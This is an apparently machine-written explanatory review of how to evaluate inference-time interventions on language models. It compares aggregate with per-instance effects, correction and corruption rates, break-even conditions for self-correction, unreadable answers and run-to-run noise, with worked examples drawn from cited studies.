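# Aggregate and per-instance reporting in evaluations of inference-time interventions

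## Interventions, instances and averages

An inference-time intervention changes how a trained AI model runs without changing its training. A developer might have a language model answer the same question twenty times and keep one answer, have it check its work before replying, or put a filter between the model and its users. Many of these methods use extra computation to improve performance, which is called test-time scaling. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models benefited from extra computation only up to the largest amount per task used in training. Tillman reads the evidence as showing that, in the past year, laboratories have begun to build models that keep improving beyond that point, perhaps only in some domains.

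Researchers usually test whether an intervention works by running the system on a test set with and without it and comparing the average scores. According to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), evaluators usually score the system on each instance, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then reduce the scores to a few summary figures such as percentage accuracy. An instance is one test item, such as a maths problem, a prompt or a long programming task. Aggregate reporting gives only the summary figures, while per-instance reporting gives the result for every item, with and without the intervention.

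A summary figure can be accurate and still mislead. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time. When a summary figure measures the change in performance from an intervention, losses on some instances can also cancel out gains on others.

### Search, verification and safety

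Search means making many attempts and keeping one. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list lie within a given distance of each other. The model writes code that compares only neighbours in the list. The code passes three of four unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code returns) but fails the fourth, because that test's list contains 1 and 1.2 but not next to each other. A search procedure discards this attempt and asks the model again until an attempt passes all four tests. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice to sample several independent outputs and take the majority answer, or the best one if a verifier (a program or model that judges answers, such as these unit tests) is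 available.

Verification means checking an answer and acting on the result. Suppose a model calculates a discounted train fare, and a second call to the same model finds that the first added the discount instead of subtracting it. The system can select a different candidate answer or send the faulty one back for revision along with the criticism. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) compares selection alone with a method that also repairs answers. The repairing method had the better average result across the benchmark in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It also solved some programming problems on which every initial candidate was wrong, which selection alone cannot do.

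Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, also tested revision, using a critic that knew the correct answer and gave hints without revealing it. Their revision results therefore indicate what good feedback could achieve, which may be much more than a model achieves by checking its own work. Across nine models and eight tasks, they found that the benefit of extra computation varied by task and shrank as problems got harder.

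Safety interventions are meant to prevent harmful output. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations during generation to push the text in some direction. A refusal instruction tells the model to decline certain requests. A filter scans the traffic and blocks what it classifies as dangerous, which might include a student's question about reaction rates as well as a request for a nerve agent recipe.

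The boundaries between these kinds are loose (search with unit tests obviously contains a verifier), and nothing below depends on drawing them sharply.

### Definitions

Number the instances in the test set from 1 to $n$. The baseline is the same system on the same instances without the intervention. Let $p_i$ be the baseline success probability on instance $i$, meaning the chance that one run succeeds, and let $q_i$ be the success probability with the intervention. The per-instance effect is

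$$d_i = q_i - p_i .$$

The aggregate effect $D$ is the average of the per-instance effects:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

The second equality regroups the sum, so anyone who has the two overall success rates can subtract one from the other to get $D$ without knowing any individual $d_i$. They cannot recover the $d_i$ from $D$, since one number cannot determine $n$ of them.

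If the scoring is graded instead of right-or-wrong, expected scores replace the probabilities. For a safety filter, "success" has to cover both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly.

The success probability $p_i$ is not directly observable. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, a fixed mean plus a random part that averages zero. With right-or-wrong scoring, the mean $x_i$ is the success probability $p_i$. A problem with success probability 0.5 yields a score of either 1 or 0, so the random part is plus or minus 0.5.

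These definitions follow the standard ones for medical treatments and social programmes. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply the same notation to language models, where $Y(a)$ is the outcome under system choice $a$ and the effect of interest is the expected difference $Y(a) - Y(a')$. In medicine the individual effect cannot be observed, because a patient either takes the drug or does not, but an evaluator can run a model both with and without the intervention. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with simulated survey respondents, computing an effect for each one from answers with and without economic information in the prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that a model can answer the same question repeatedly with no memory of its earlier answers, which no human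 subject can do. The $d_i$ are therefore measurable, with a precision that depends on how many times the evaluator runs the model.

### One average, three patterns

Suppose a test set has ten problems, the baseline solves each with probability 0.5, and the intervention has an aggregate effect of 0.1. The expected number of solved problems then rises from five to six, which could happen in several ways. In the even pattern, every problem's solve probability rises by 0.1. In the concentrated pattern, two problems gain 0.5 and the other eight don't change. In the mixed pattern, four problems gain 0.5, two lose 0.5 and four don't change.

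| Pattern | Average effect | Standard deviation of effects | Share harmed | Expected solved, one attempt each | Expected solved, three attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 5 | 8.75 |
| Even | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 9.36 |
| Concentrated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0% | 6 | 9.0 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.37 | 20% | 6 | 7.5 |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent and that a checker recognises a correct answer. A problem with success probability $p$ is then solved within three attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^3$.

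The patterns lead to the same decision if the developer must switch the intervention on or off for all problems, allows one attempt per problem, expects the same mix of problems in future and cares only about the total. In that case only the average matters, and the developer should switch the intervention on unless its overhead is too high. If any of these conditions changes, the best decision can differ between the patterns.

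If the intervention is expensive and the developer can recognise the two responsive problems in the concentrated pattern, applying it only to them keeps the whole gain at a fifth of the cost. In the even pattern, this saving isn't possible without losing a gain of 0.1 on every problem left out. In the mixed pattern, leaving out the two harmed problems doubles the average gain to 0.2, apart from any saving on cost.

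Retries affect the choice more. With three attempts per problem, the mixed pattern solves 7.5 problems on average against the baseline's 8.75, so a developer who chose by the one-attempt average would have picked the worse system. Retries can't help on the two problems whose success probability dropped to zero, or on the four that improved and now succeed every time.

The average gain can also depend on the mix of problems. If responsive problems make up half of next month's work instead of a fifth, the concentrated pattern gives an average gain of 0.25, while the even pattern still gives 0.1.

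Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) give a close precedent for this example in *Causal quartets*. They show four patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1: constant, mildly varying but always positive, widely varying with both signs, and mostly zero with a few large gains. They also describe a doctor who planned a drug trial on the assumption that survival would rise by 25 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, that could mean that the drug saves 250, while 300 live and 450 die either way. It could also mean that the drug saves 350 and kills 100. They conclude that an average effect is not a general property of a treatment, because "it depends on who is being averaged over."

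### Four questions

Reports that give only a single average tend to conflate four questions with separate answers: what the average effect is, how much the effect varies across instances, what share of instances the intervention harms, and how it affects a specified kind of instance.

The average effect is $D$, and the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ around $D$. This measures how far a typical instance departs from the average, but not whether any instance got worse. If half the problems in a test set gain 0.3 and the other half lose 0.1, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, exactly as in the concentrated pattern. But half of these problems got worse, while none did in the concentrated pattern.

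Evaluations should therefore report harm separately, as the share of instances with $d_i < 0$. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the corresponding share of people the "fraction negatively affected". Suppose half the users of a website click on something under the old design and half do under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. The average effect is zero in both cases, so Kallus argues against calling a change "harmless" because its average effect is zero. The share harmed counts a loss of 0.01 the same as a loss of 0.5, so evaluations should also report the size of the losses.

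An intervention's effect can also be averaged over instances that someone can pick out in advance, such as geometry problems, prompts in Swahili or tasks above a certain length. Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect, which *Causal Inference* (2025) defines as the average effect among individuals who share given characteristics. The effect can differ widely between groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a safety filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A test set with nineteen of the MMLU questions for every GPQA question would have an overall rate of about 2.7%, which would be correct for that set but of little use to a chemist whose questions resemble those in GPQA.

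The effect on a named kind is still an average, so it can hide opposite effects within the group, just as $D$ can. It is also harder to estimate. Gelman and colleagues note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times the sample needed to estimate the overall effect. This is a fair reason for small studies to report the overall average first, but that average is still not an answer to the other three questions.

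### Paired evaluation

Paired evaluation runs the baseline and the intervention on the same instances and keeps the results matched. An evaluator needs it to measure how much the effect varies across instances and what share of them the intervention harms. The average effect, overall or for a named kind of instance, requires only the difference between the two success rates, provided both come from comparable instances. Logs from ordinary use often don't meet that condition. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. A plain comparison of logged results may then make the larger model look worse only because it received harder queries.

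Pairing also makes the estimate of the average more precise. Miller shows that the variance of the estimated difference falls by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two systems' mean scores on a question. The reduction is larger when the same questions are hard for both systems. In Miller's worked example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, no randomness in the score on a given question and a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops by a third. A model's scores with and without an intervention will often be more strongly correlated than that.

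Wang separates the two remaining sources of variation. Prediction noise is the variation in results when the same model answers the same instance again, and data noise is the variation that arises because the evaluators could have drawn a different sample of instances. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in its *New Report* of February 2026 between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions in the test set, and generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Data noise matters only for claims about generalized accuracy.

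Matched results let evaluators count corrected and broken answers separately, and *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) expresses accuracy after an intervention as the original accuracy plus the corrected share minus the broken share. But with only one matched run per instance, these counts may not show how the intervention's effect is spread across instances. If each system runs once, independently, on each of the ten problems in the earlier example, the expected number of changes from right to wrong is two in every pattern. In the even pattern, each of the ten problems changes from right to wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the concentrated pattern, the eight unaffected problems contribute 0.25 each. In the mixed pattern, the two harmed problems contribute 0.5 each and the four unaffected ones contribute 0.25 each. The expected number of changes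 from wrong to right is also the same in every pattern, at three. The evaluator has to run each problem many times to tell the patterns apart.

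## Gains and losses behind a net change

When an evaluator scores each answer right or wrong before and after an intervention, every instance falls into one of four cells.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Kept: $N_{RR}$ | Corrupted: $N_{RW}$ |
| Wrong at first | Corrected: $N_{WR}$ | Still wrong: $N_{WW}$ |

The correction rate $c$ is the share of initially wrong answers that the intervention makes right. The corruption rate $\gamma$ is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong:

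$$c = \frac{N_{WR}}{N_{WR}+N_{WW}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N_{RW}}{N_{RR}+N_{RW}} .$$

### The break-even condition

Let $N$ be the number of instances, $p_0$ the share right at first and $p_1$ the share right afterwards. The number of right answers is $N_{RR}+N_{RW}$ before the intervention and $N_{RR}+N_{WR}$ after it. The kept answers appear in both sums and cancel, which leaves

$$N(p_1-p_0) = N_{WR}-N_{RW} .$$

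There are $N(1-p_0)$ wrong answers to correct and $Np_0$ right answers to corrupt, so $N_{WR}=N(1-p_0)c$ and $N_{RW}=Np_0\gamma$. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$p_1-p_0=(1-p_0)\,c-p_0\,\gamma .$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting. It holds for any set of paired results, whatever the model does. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, which means when

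$$c>\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\gamma .$$

The multiplier $p_0/(1-p_0)$ is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 at a baseline accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at a baseline accuracy of 0.95.

Suppose a checking step corrects 40% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones. If 75 of 100 answers are right at first, the step corrects 10 and corrupts about 4, for a net gain of about 6. If 95 are right at first, it corrects 2 and corrupts nearly 5, for a net loss of almost 3. A developer who moves the step from an old model to a better one can therefore turn a gain into a loss, even if both rates stay the same. When 95% of answers are right at first, any corruption rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) produces a net loss, even if the step corrects every wrong answer.

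Rearranging the same condition gives $p_0 < c/(c+\gamma)$, which in this example means a baseline below 0.889. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the two rates to repeated rounds of revision. If both rates stay constant, and their sum is between zero and one, accuracy moves closer to $c/(c+\gamma)$ with every round. In this example, it would rise towards 0.889 from a start of 0.75 and fall towards it from a start of 0.95. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because the problems still wrong after one round are probably harder than average.

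### Helper solutions

Reitich tested two models on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again when it was shown the other model's worked solution.

| Solution passed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Mistral to Llama 3.2 | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 83.8% | 67.4% |
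| From Llama 3.2 to Mistral | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 initially had only 81 wrong answers. Even if Mistral's solutions had led it to correct all of them, the 114 corrupted answers would have left it with lower accuracy.

Mistral gained 50.6 points, in large part because its baseline was low. With the same two rates and a baseline of 95%, accuracy would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Mistral with Llama's help did barely better than Llama alone (85.2% against 83.8%), so a developer who had both models could have got most of the benefit by using Llama's answers.

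Reitich also ran a test on programming tasks, where success means passing a set of unit tests. Llama 3.2 wrote one program for each of 960 tasks, and 357 of them passed. When Reitich asked Llama to revise those 357 programs, the revision broke 28. When the request also included a helper artifact, extra material that Mistral had generated for the task, the revision broke 100. The corruption rate rose from 7.8% to 28.0%, an increase of 20.2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 15.4 to 24.9. Eighty-three programs failed only with the helper, and 11 failed only without it.

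This test left out the 603 programs that failed at first, so it doesn't show whether the helper was worth having overall. For the total number of passing programs to rise, revision would need to repair more than 100 of those 603 programs (about one in six) with the helper, but only about one in twenty without it.

Two more of Reitich's experiments bear on whether an evaluator can measure these rates once and reuse them. In one, a judge model picked among four candidate answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The baseline answer came first in the list, and the judge chose it 79% of the time. Shuffling the list raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the estimated corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems, which could be chance. The order of the candidates therefore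 changed the judge's behaviour a good deal but average accuracy very little. On the 28 problems where the baseline answer was wrong and a right alternative was available, shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3%. On the 81 where the candidates differed but none improved on the baseline answer, it lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3%.

The other experiment changed the mix of problems. Reitich estimated Mistral's two rates from arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of levels, and by 7.1 points when they all came from a single level. Estimating separate rates for each level cut the single-level error to about 3.8 points. The two rates are therefore specific to a particular prompt, input and mix of problems, much as the average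 effect is.

### What totals alone reveal

Many published evaluations give only the accuracy before and after an intervention. A well-known example is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested self-correction on GPT-4 as of August 2023. The model reviewed and revised its own answers without outside feedback. It answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of self-correction.

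Reitich works out from these totals that GPT-4 must have corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it corrected between 0 and 9 and corrupted between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

The general rule for the share of all answers that the intervention corrupted is

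$$\max(0,\;p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\frac{N_{RW}}{N}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\;1-p_1) .$$

The lower bound holds because any net loss must come from corrupted answers. The upper bound holds because every corrupted answer was right at first and wrong at the end, so corrupted answers can't outnumber either the initial right answers or the final wrong ones. For GPT-4, the formula gives 0.04 to 0.085, or 8 to 17 corrupted answers out of 200.

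The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of $p_0$, $1-p_0$, $p_1$ and $1-p_1$. Totals are therefore fairly informative when accuracy is close to 0 or 100% and nearly useless when it is near 50%. If an intervention raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, it may have corrupted anywhere from 0 to 45% of all answers.

Total accuracy alone can sometimes prove serious harm. Huang and colleagues found that one round of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Self-correction must have changed between 37.7% and 61.9% of all answers from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards another option.

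Knowing how a procedure works can narrow the range further. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the true answers to stop GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right. Accuracy rose from 191 to 195 out of 200, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four answers. This version can't lower accuracy, however badly the model judges its own work, so the gain is poor evidence that self-correction works in practice.

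Huang and colleagues broke down how GPT-3.5's answers to GSM8K problems changed after two rounds of self-correction. The model's final answer differed from its first on about a quarter of the problems, but its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Kallus shows how to tighten the bounds with covariates, which are characteristics of each case that the evaluator knows beforehand. The method applies the bounds separately to each group of cases with the same characteristics, then averages over the groups. Suppose a test set is half algebra and half geometry, and a new prompt leaves overall accuracy at 50%. From the totals alone, the share of corrupted answers could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. But if accuracy fell from 90% to 50% in algebra and rose from 10% to 50% in geometry, the prompt must have corrupted 40% to 50% of the algebra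 answers and 0 to 10% of the geometry answers, or 20% to 30% of all answers.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people, with re-employment within six months as the outcome. Switching from privately run to publicly run counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The data were compatible with the switch harming nobody until covariates were included, which raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed above zero. Some people must therefore have done worse under the public programme, although the data don't identify them. Even unlimited data would give only a range for the share harmed, unless within each group of people with the same covariates at least one programme always led to the same outcome.

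An evaluator who keeps paired results for a model can count the corrupted answers and doesn't need such bounds. A list of 200 pairs of marks for GPT-4 would have replaced "8 to 17" with a single number. That number would describe those particular runs, and prediction noise could account for some of the changes counted.

### Self-correction in 2026

Several studies in 2026 published the breakdown of gains and losses. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (which causal conclusions follow from correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that included SAT problems (a type of logic puzzle), BBEH (a hard reasoning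 benchmark) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

The table below shows some of their results. The "needed" column gives the correction rate at which the gains would have equaled the losses.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy at first | Change (points) | Corruption rate | Correction rate | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | +25.5 | 19.1% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
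| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | −1.1 | 5.4% | 35.0% | 45.6% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | +6.5 | 4.2% | 48.1% | 16.3% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | +22.2 | 0.7% | 57.5% | 1.0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | −0.5 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | +2.5 | 77.3% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

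The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points because it had few right answers to lose, while the larger one, which had more than eight right answers for every wrong one, lost 1.1 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 26% of the BBEH multiple-choice questions, for a net change of half a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, it lost more than three-quarters of its initially right answers, but its overall accuracy still rose. Its accuracy was 11% on multiple-choice questions, so many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, and losing them is weaker evidence of damage than it seems.

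A net change of about zero can also mean that no answers switched between right and wrong. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers on GSM8K before and after revision, because the procedure let the model keep its original answer and it nearly always did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a similar net change, from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones.

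Readers who compare studies need to check the denominator of each flip rate. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines its flip rates as shares of all answers, and Stav and colleagues do the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, 44 corrupted answers are 3.3% of all 1,319 answers but 19.1% of the 230 that were right at first. Subtracting the 3.3% from the share of all answers that were corrected gives the net change. A user whose answer was already right faces the 19.1% risk.

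Stav and colleagues provide the best evidence that self-correction without outside feedback can work. Pooled across their models, it significantly improved results on every benchmark. It did especially well on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Across the task types in BBEH, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), although AI judges rated how verifiable each task was. These results fit Huang and colleagues' explanation for the earlier failures, that models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

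*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied repeated repair of programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that whether a failed program is later fixed depends overwhelmingly on the task.

Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded instructions for revising the same initial BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased corruptions more than corrections.

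Extra information can help by making a model more cautious. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) examined models that correct speech recognition output. When a model corrected its own draft without hearing the recording, it altered between 12.8% and 31.9% of error-free drafts, depending on the dataset. In one example, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When the model also had the recording, its repairs fell by 0.15 to 0.74 percentage points, but its damage fell by more, 0.88 to 2.83 points. The figures for error-free drafts are rough because some rest on few drafts and include spelling-only changes.

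If corrections and corruptions are both common, a developer would like to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, to make that choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, using the gate lost the entire 27.6-point gain from revising everything. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some gates may not have been tested on data kept separate from their training. They still show why a gate should be compared with both never revising and always revising.

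### Corrected answers or readable ones?

A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text. If the model reaches its word limit before stating an answer, or states it in an unexpected format, the program marks the response wrong. If the model then states the right answer in a readable format on a second turn, the change looks like a correction, even if the model had already found that answer on the first turn. A right answer can also seem to become wrong when a long revision runs out of space.

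Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, argue that this accounts for most of what researchers have measured as self-correction. They split the net change into three parts:

$$p_1-p_0=\Delta_{\text{content}}+\Delta_{\text{recovered}}-\Delta_{\text{lost}} .$$

The content part is corrections minus corruptions among instances where both answers were readable. The recovered part is the share of instances that went from unreadable to right, and the lost part is the share that went from right to unreadable. All three are shares of the whole test set, so the content part plus the recovered part minus the lost part equals the net change, and this split is as exact as the identity for the two rates.

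Chen and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and task twice, first with prompts that often led to cut-off answers and then with clearer prompts and more space for answers. The apparent effect of self-correction changed sign in four of the eight. On MMLU, for example, self-correction seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's score by 5.3 points with the first prompts and raise it by 8.0 points with the second. Most of the difference came from unreadable answers, which were mainly revisions in the first run and initial answers in the second.

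Better prompts could also have improved the reasoning, so Chen and colleagues tried a more direct test. They kept the text the models had already written and forced each model to finish with a readable answer, for instance by allowing only the letters of the available options. If format explains an apparent gain, forcing readable answers should shrink that gain towards the content part. Where at least 8% of the initial answers had been unreadable, the forced answers closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content part. The largest apparent gain, 14.5 points for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, fell to 5.3 points.

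That still leaves about five points on MMLU for both the 4B and 9B models, where the content part was close to zero. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why. Real corrections may be concentrated among the answers that were unreadable at first, or the forced ending may prompt the model to answer the question again.

The objection also has clear exceptions. On TriviaQA, which consists of short factual questions, the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters made real gains of roughly one to five points. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed the content of their answers, usually for the worse. Five of their six combinations of model and task showed net content losses of 2.3 to 5.3 points. Chen and colleagues also tested two models much larger than those in the main experiments, which had up to 12 billion parameters. They found no content effect in the larger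 models, but most of these results failed the study's own quality threshold because too many answers were unreadable.

The objection affects what a correction rate is evidence of and what a developer should do about it, but not the accounting, since an unreadable answer counts as wrong both before and after revision. If other software has to read the answer, making it readable is a real improvement, but a developer can do that with less computation than a full revision takes. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-4B to complete the phrase "Therefore, my final answer is", it gave the right answer on 63.5% of the GSM8K problems where its first answer had been unreadable, compared with 19.2% after two rounds of revision. Adding "unreadable" as a third row and column to the table of right and wrong answers would show which kind of repair a system needs.

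In Zhang's results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, both answers were readable on all but five of 1,319 problems, so unreadable answers can explain at most five of the model's 58 changes. However, about half of its initial reasoning had reached the length limit, and the second pass may have helped partly by giving the model more room to think. The 25.5-point gain of Llama-3.1-8B calls for more caution. Its initial accuracy of 17.4% is surprisingly low, given that Llama 3.2 scored 71.8% on the same problems in Reitich's experiments. Many of its 381 corrections may therefore have repaired the format or length of the first answer. Zhang checked the records in detail only for OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

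The length allowed for a revision can also affect how gains and losses are related. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied how models respond when a user challenges their answer. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then tested whether the same probe could predict which right answers it would abandon. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, the probe for Qwen3-4B scored 0.59 to 0.67 when replies were cut off at 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), and 0.41 to 0.49 when they could run to 1,024 tokens. This suggests that when the model has little room, correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones partly reflect one general tendency to change the answer, and that this shared signal disappears with more room.

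## Real per-instance effects and run-to-run noise

Most correction and corruption rates come from one answer before the intervention and one after it for each instance. These rates describe those runs accurately, but whether the intervention harms an instance depends on the success probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, and a single pair of answers is very weak evidence about those. The main objection to per-instance reporting is that much of the apparent help and harm may be prediction noise.

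### Flips without any effect

If a model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.5, a baseline run gets about 50 right. An independent run with an intervention that does nothing gets about 25 of those 50 wrong and about 25 of the other 50 right. About half the problems have flipped and the correction and corruption rates are both about 50%, but the aggregate effect is about zero. A reader who attributed the flips to the intervention would wrongly conclude that it did serious harm on a quarter of the problems, harm that doesn't show in the average.

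If a problem's success probability stays at $p$ between runs, its answer flips from right to wrong with probability $p(1-p)$, and from wrong to right with the same probability. The total chance of a flip is therefore 50% at $p=0.5$, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Noise alone can produce a high correction rate. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.9, a plain rerun turns 90% of its wrong answers into right ones.

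When a model solves a problem in a run without an intervention and fails it in a run with one, the change may be noise. An intervention that always turned success into failure would be certain to produce this result, but an intervention with no effect would produce it a quarter of the time on a problem with even odds of success. The result is therefore only four times as likely under the most extreme harm as under noise, and total reversals are probably much rarer than problems with middling odds. Noise can also hide harm. If an intervention cuts a problem's success probability from 0.9 to 0.6, both runs still succeed 54% of the time.

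### Separating the two kinds of noise

Wang splits the variance of a model's score $A$ into data noise and prediction noise, where $x$ is the question and $\epsilon$ is the randomness of a particular run:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}} .$$

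The same split works for the difference between an intervention and its baseline. With right-or-wrong scoring and $K$ independent runs of each instance in each condition, the variance of the observed differences is

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_i)+\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i(1-p_i)+q_i(1-q_i)\big] .$$

The data noise in a paired comparison is thus the variance of the per-instance effects, which per-instance reporting is meant to measure. More runs reduce the prediction noise but do not change the variance of the effects. The table applies the formula to the three patterns of ten problems from the earlier example.

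| Pattern | Variance of effects | Prediction noise, one run | Total, one run | Total, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Concentrated | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.085 |
| Mixed | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.175 |

With one run per condition, the total is the same in every pattern, as the expected numbers of flips were, but with ten runs it differs between patterns.

Averaging over runs also makes the estimate of the aggregate effect more precise. Wang works through the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one model's score is about 4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two unpaired scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, so the difference must be at least about 11 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level.

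| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

These figures are for typical pairs of language models. Wang compared more than 100,000 such pairs across many benchmarks and found that paired prediction noise usually exceeds paired data noise, so averaging usually helps. It should help even more when the two systems are nearly the same, which is often true of a model with and without an intervention. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the data part of the standard error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, was about a sixth of the prediction part.

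For a claim about one named instance, the only relevant uncertainty is prediction noise. Running that instance more times reduces this noise, but adding questions to the test set does not.

### A model compared with itself

Prediction noise can remain even when a model runs greedily, always picking the most probable next token. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied which problems Qwen3-8B gained and lost through self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. As a control, they ran an untrained copy greedily through the same evaluation twice. On 200 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the untrained copy seemed to lose nine problems and gain six. Those counts are the measured null for a comparison of single greedy answers.

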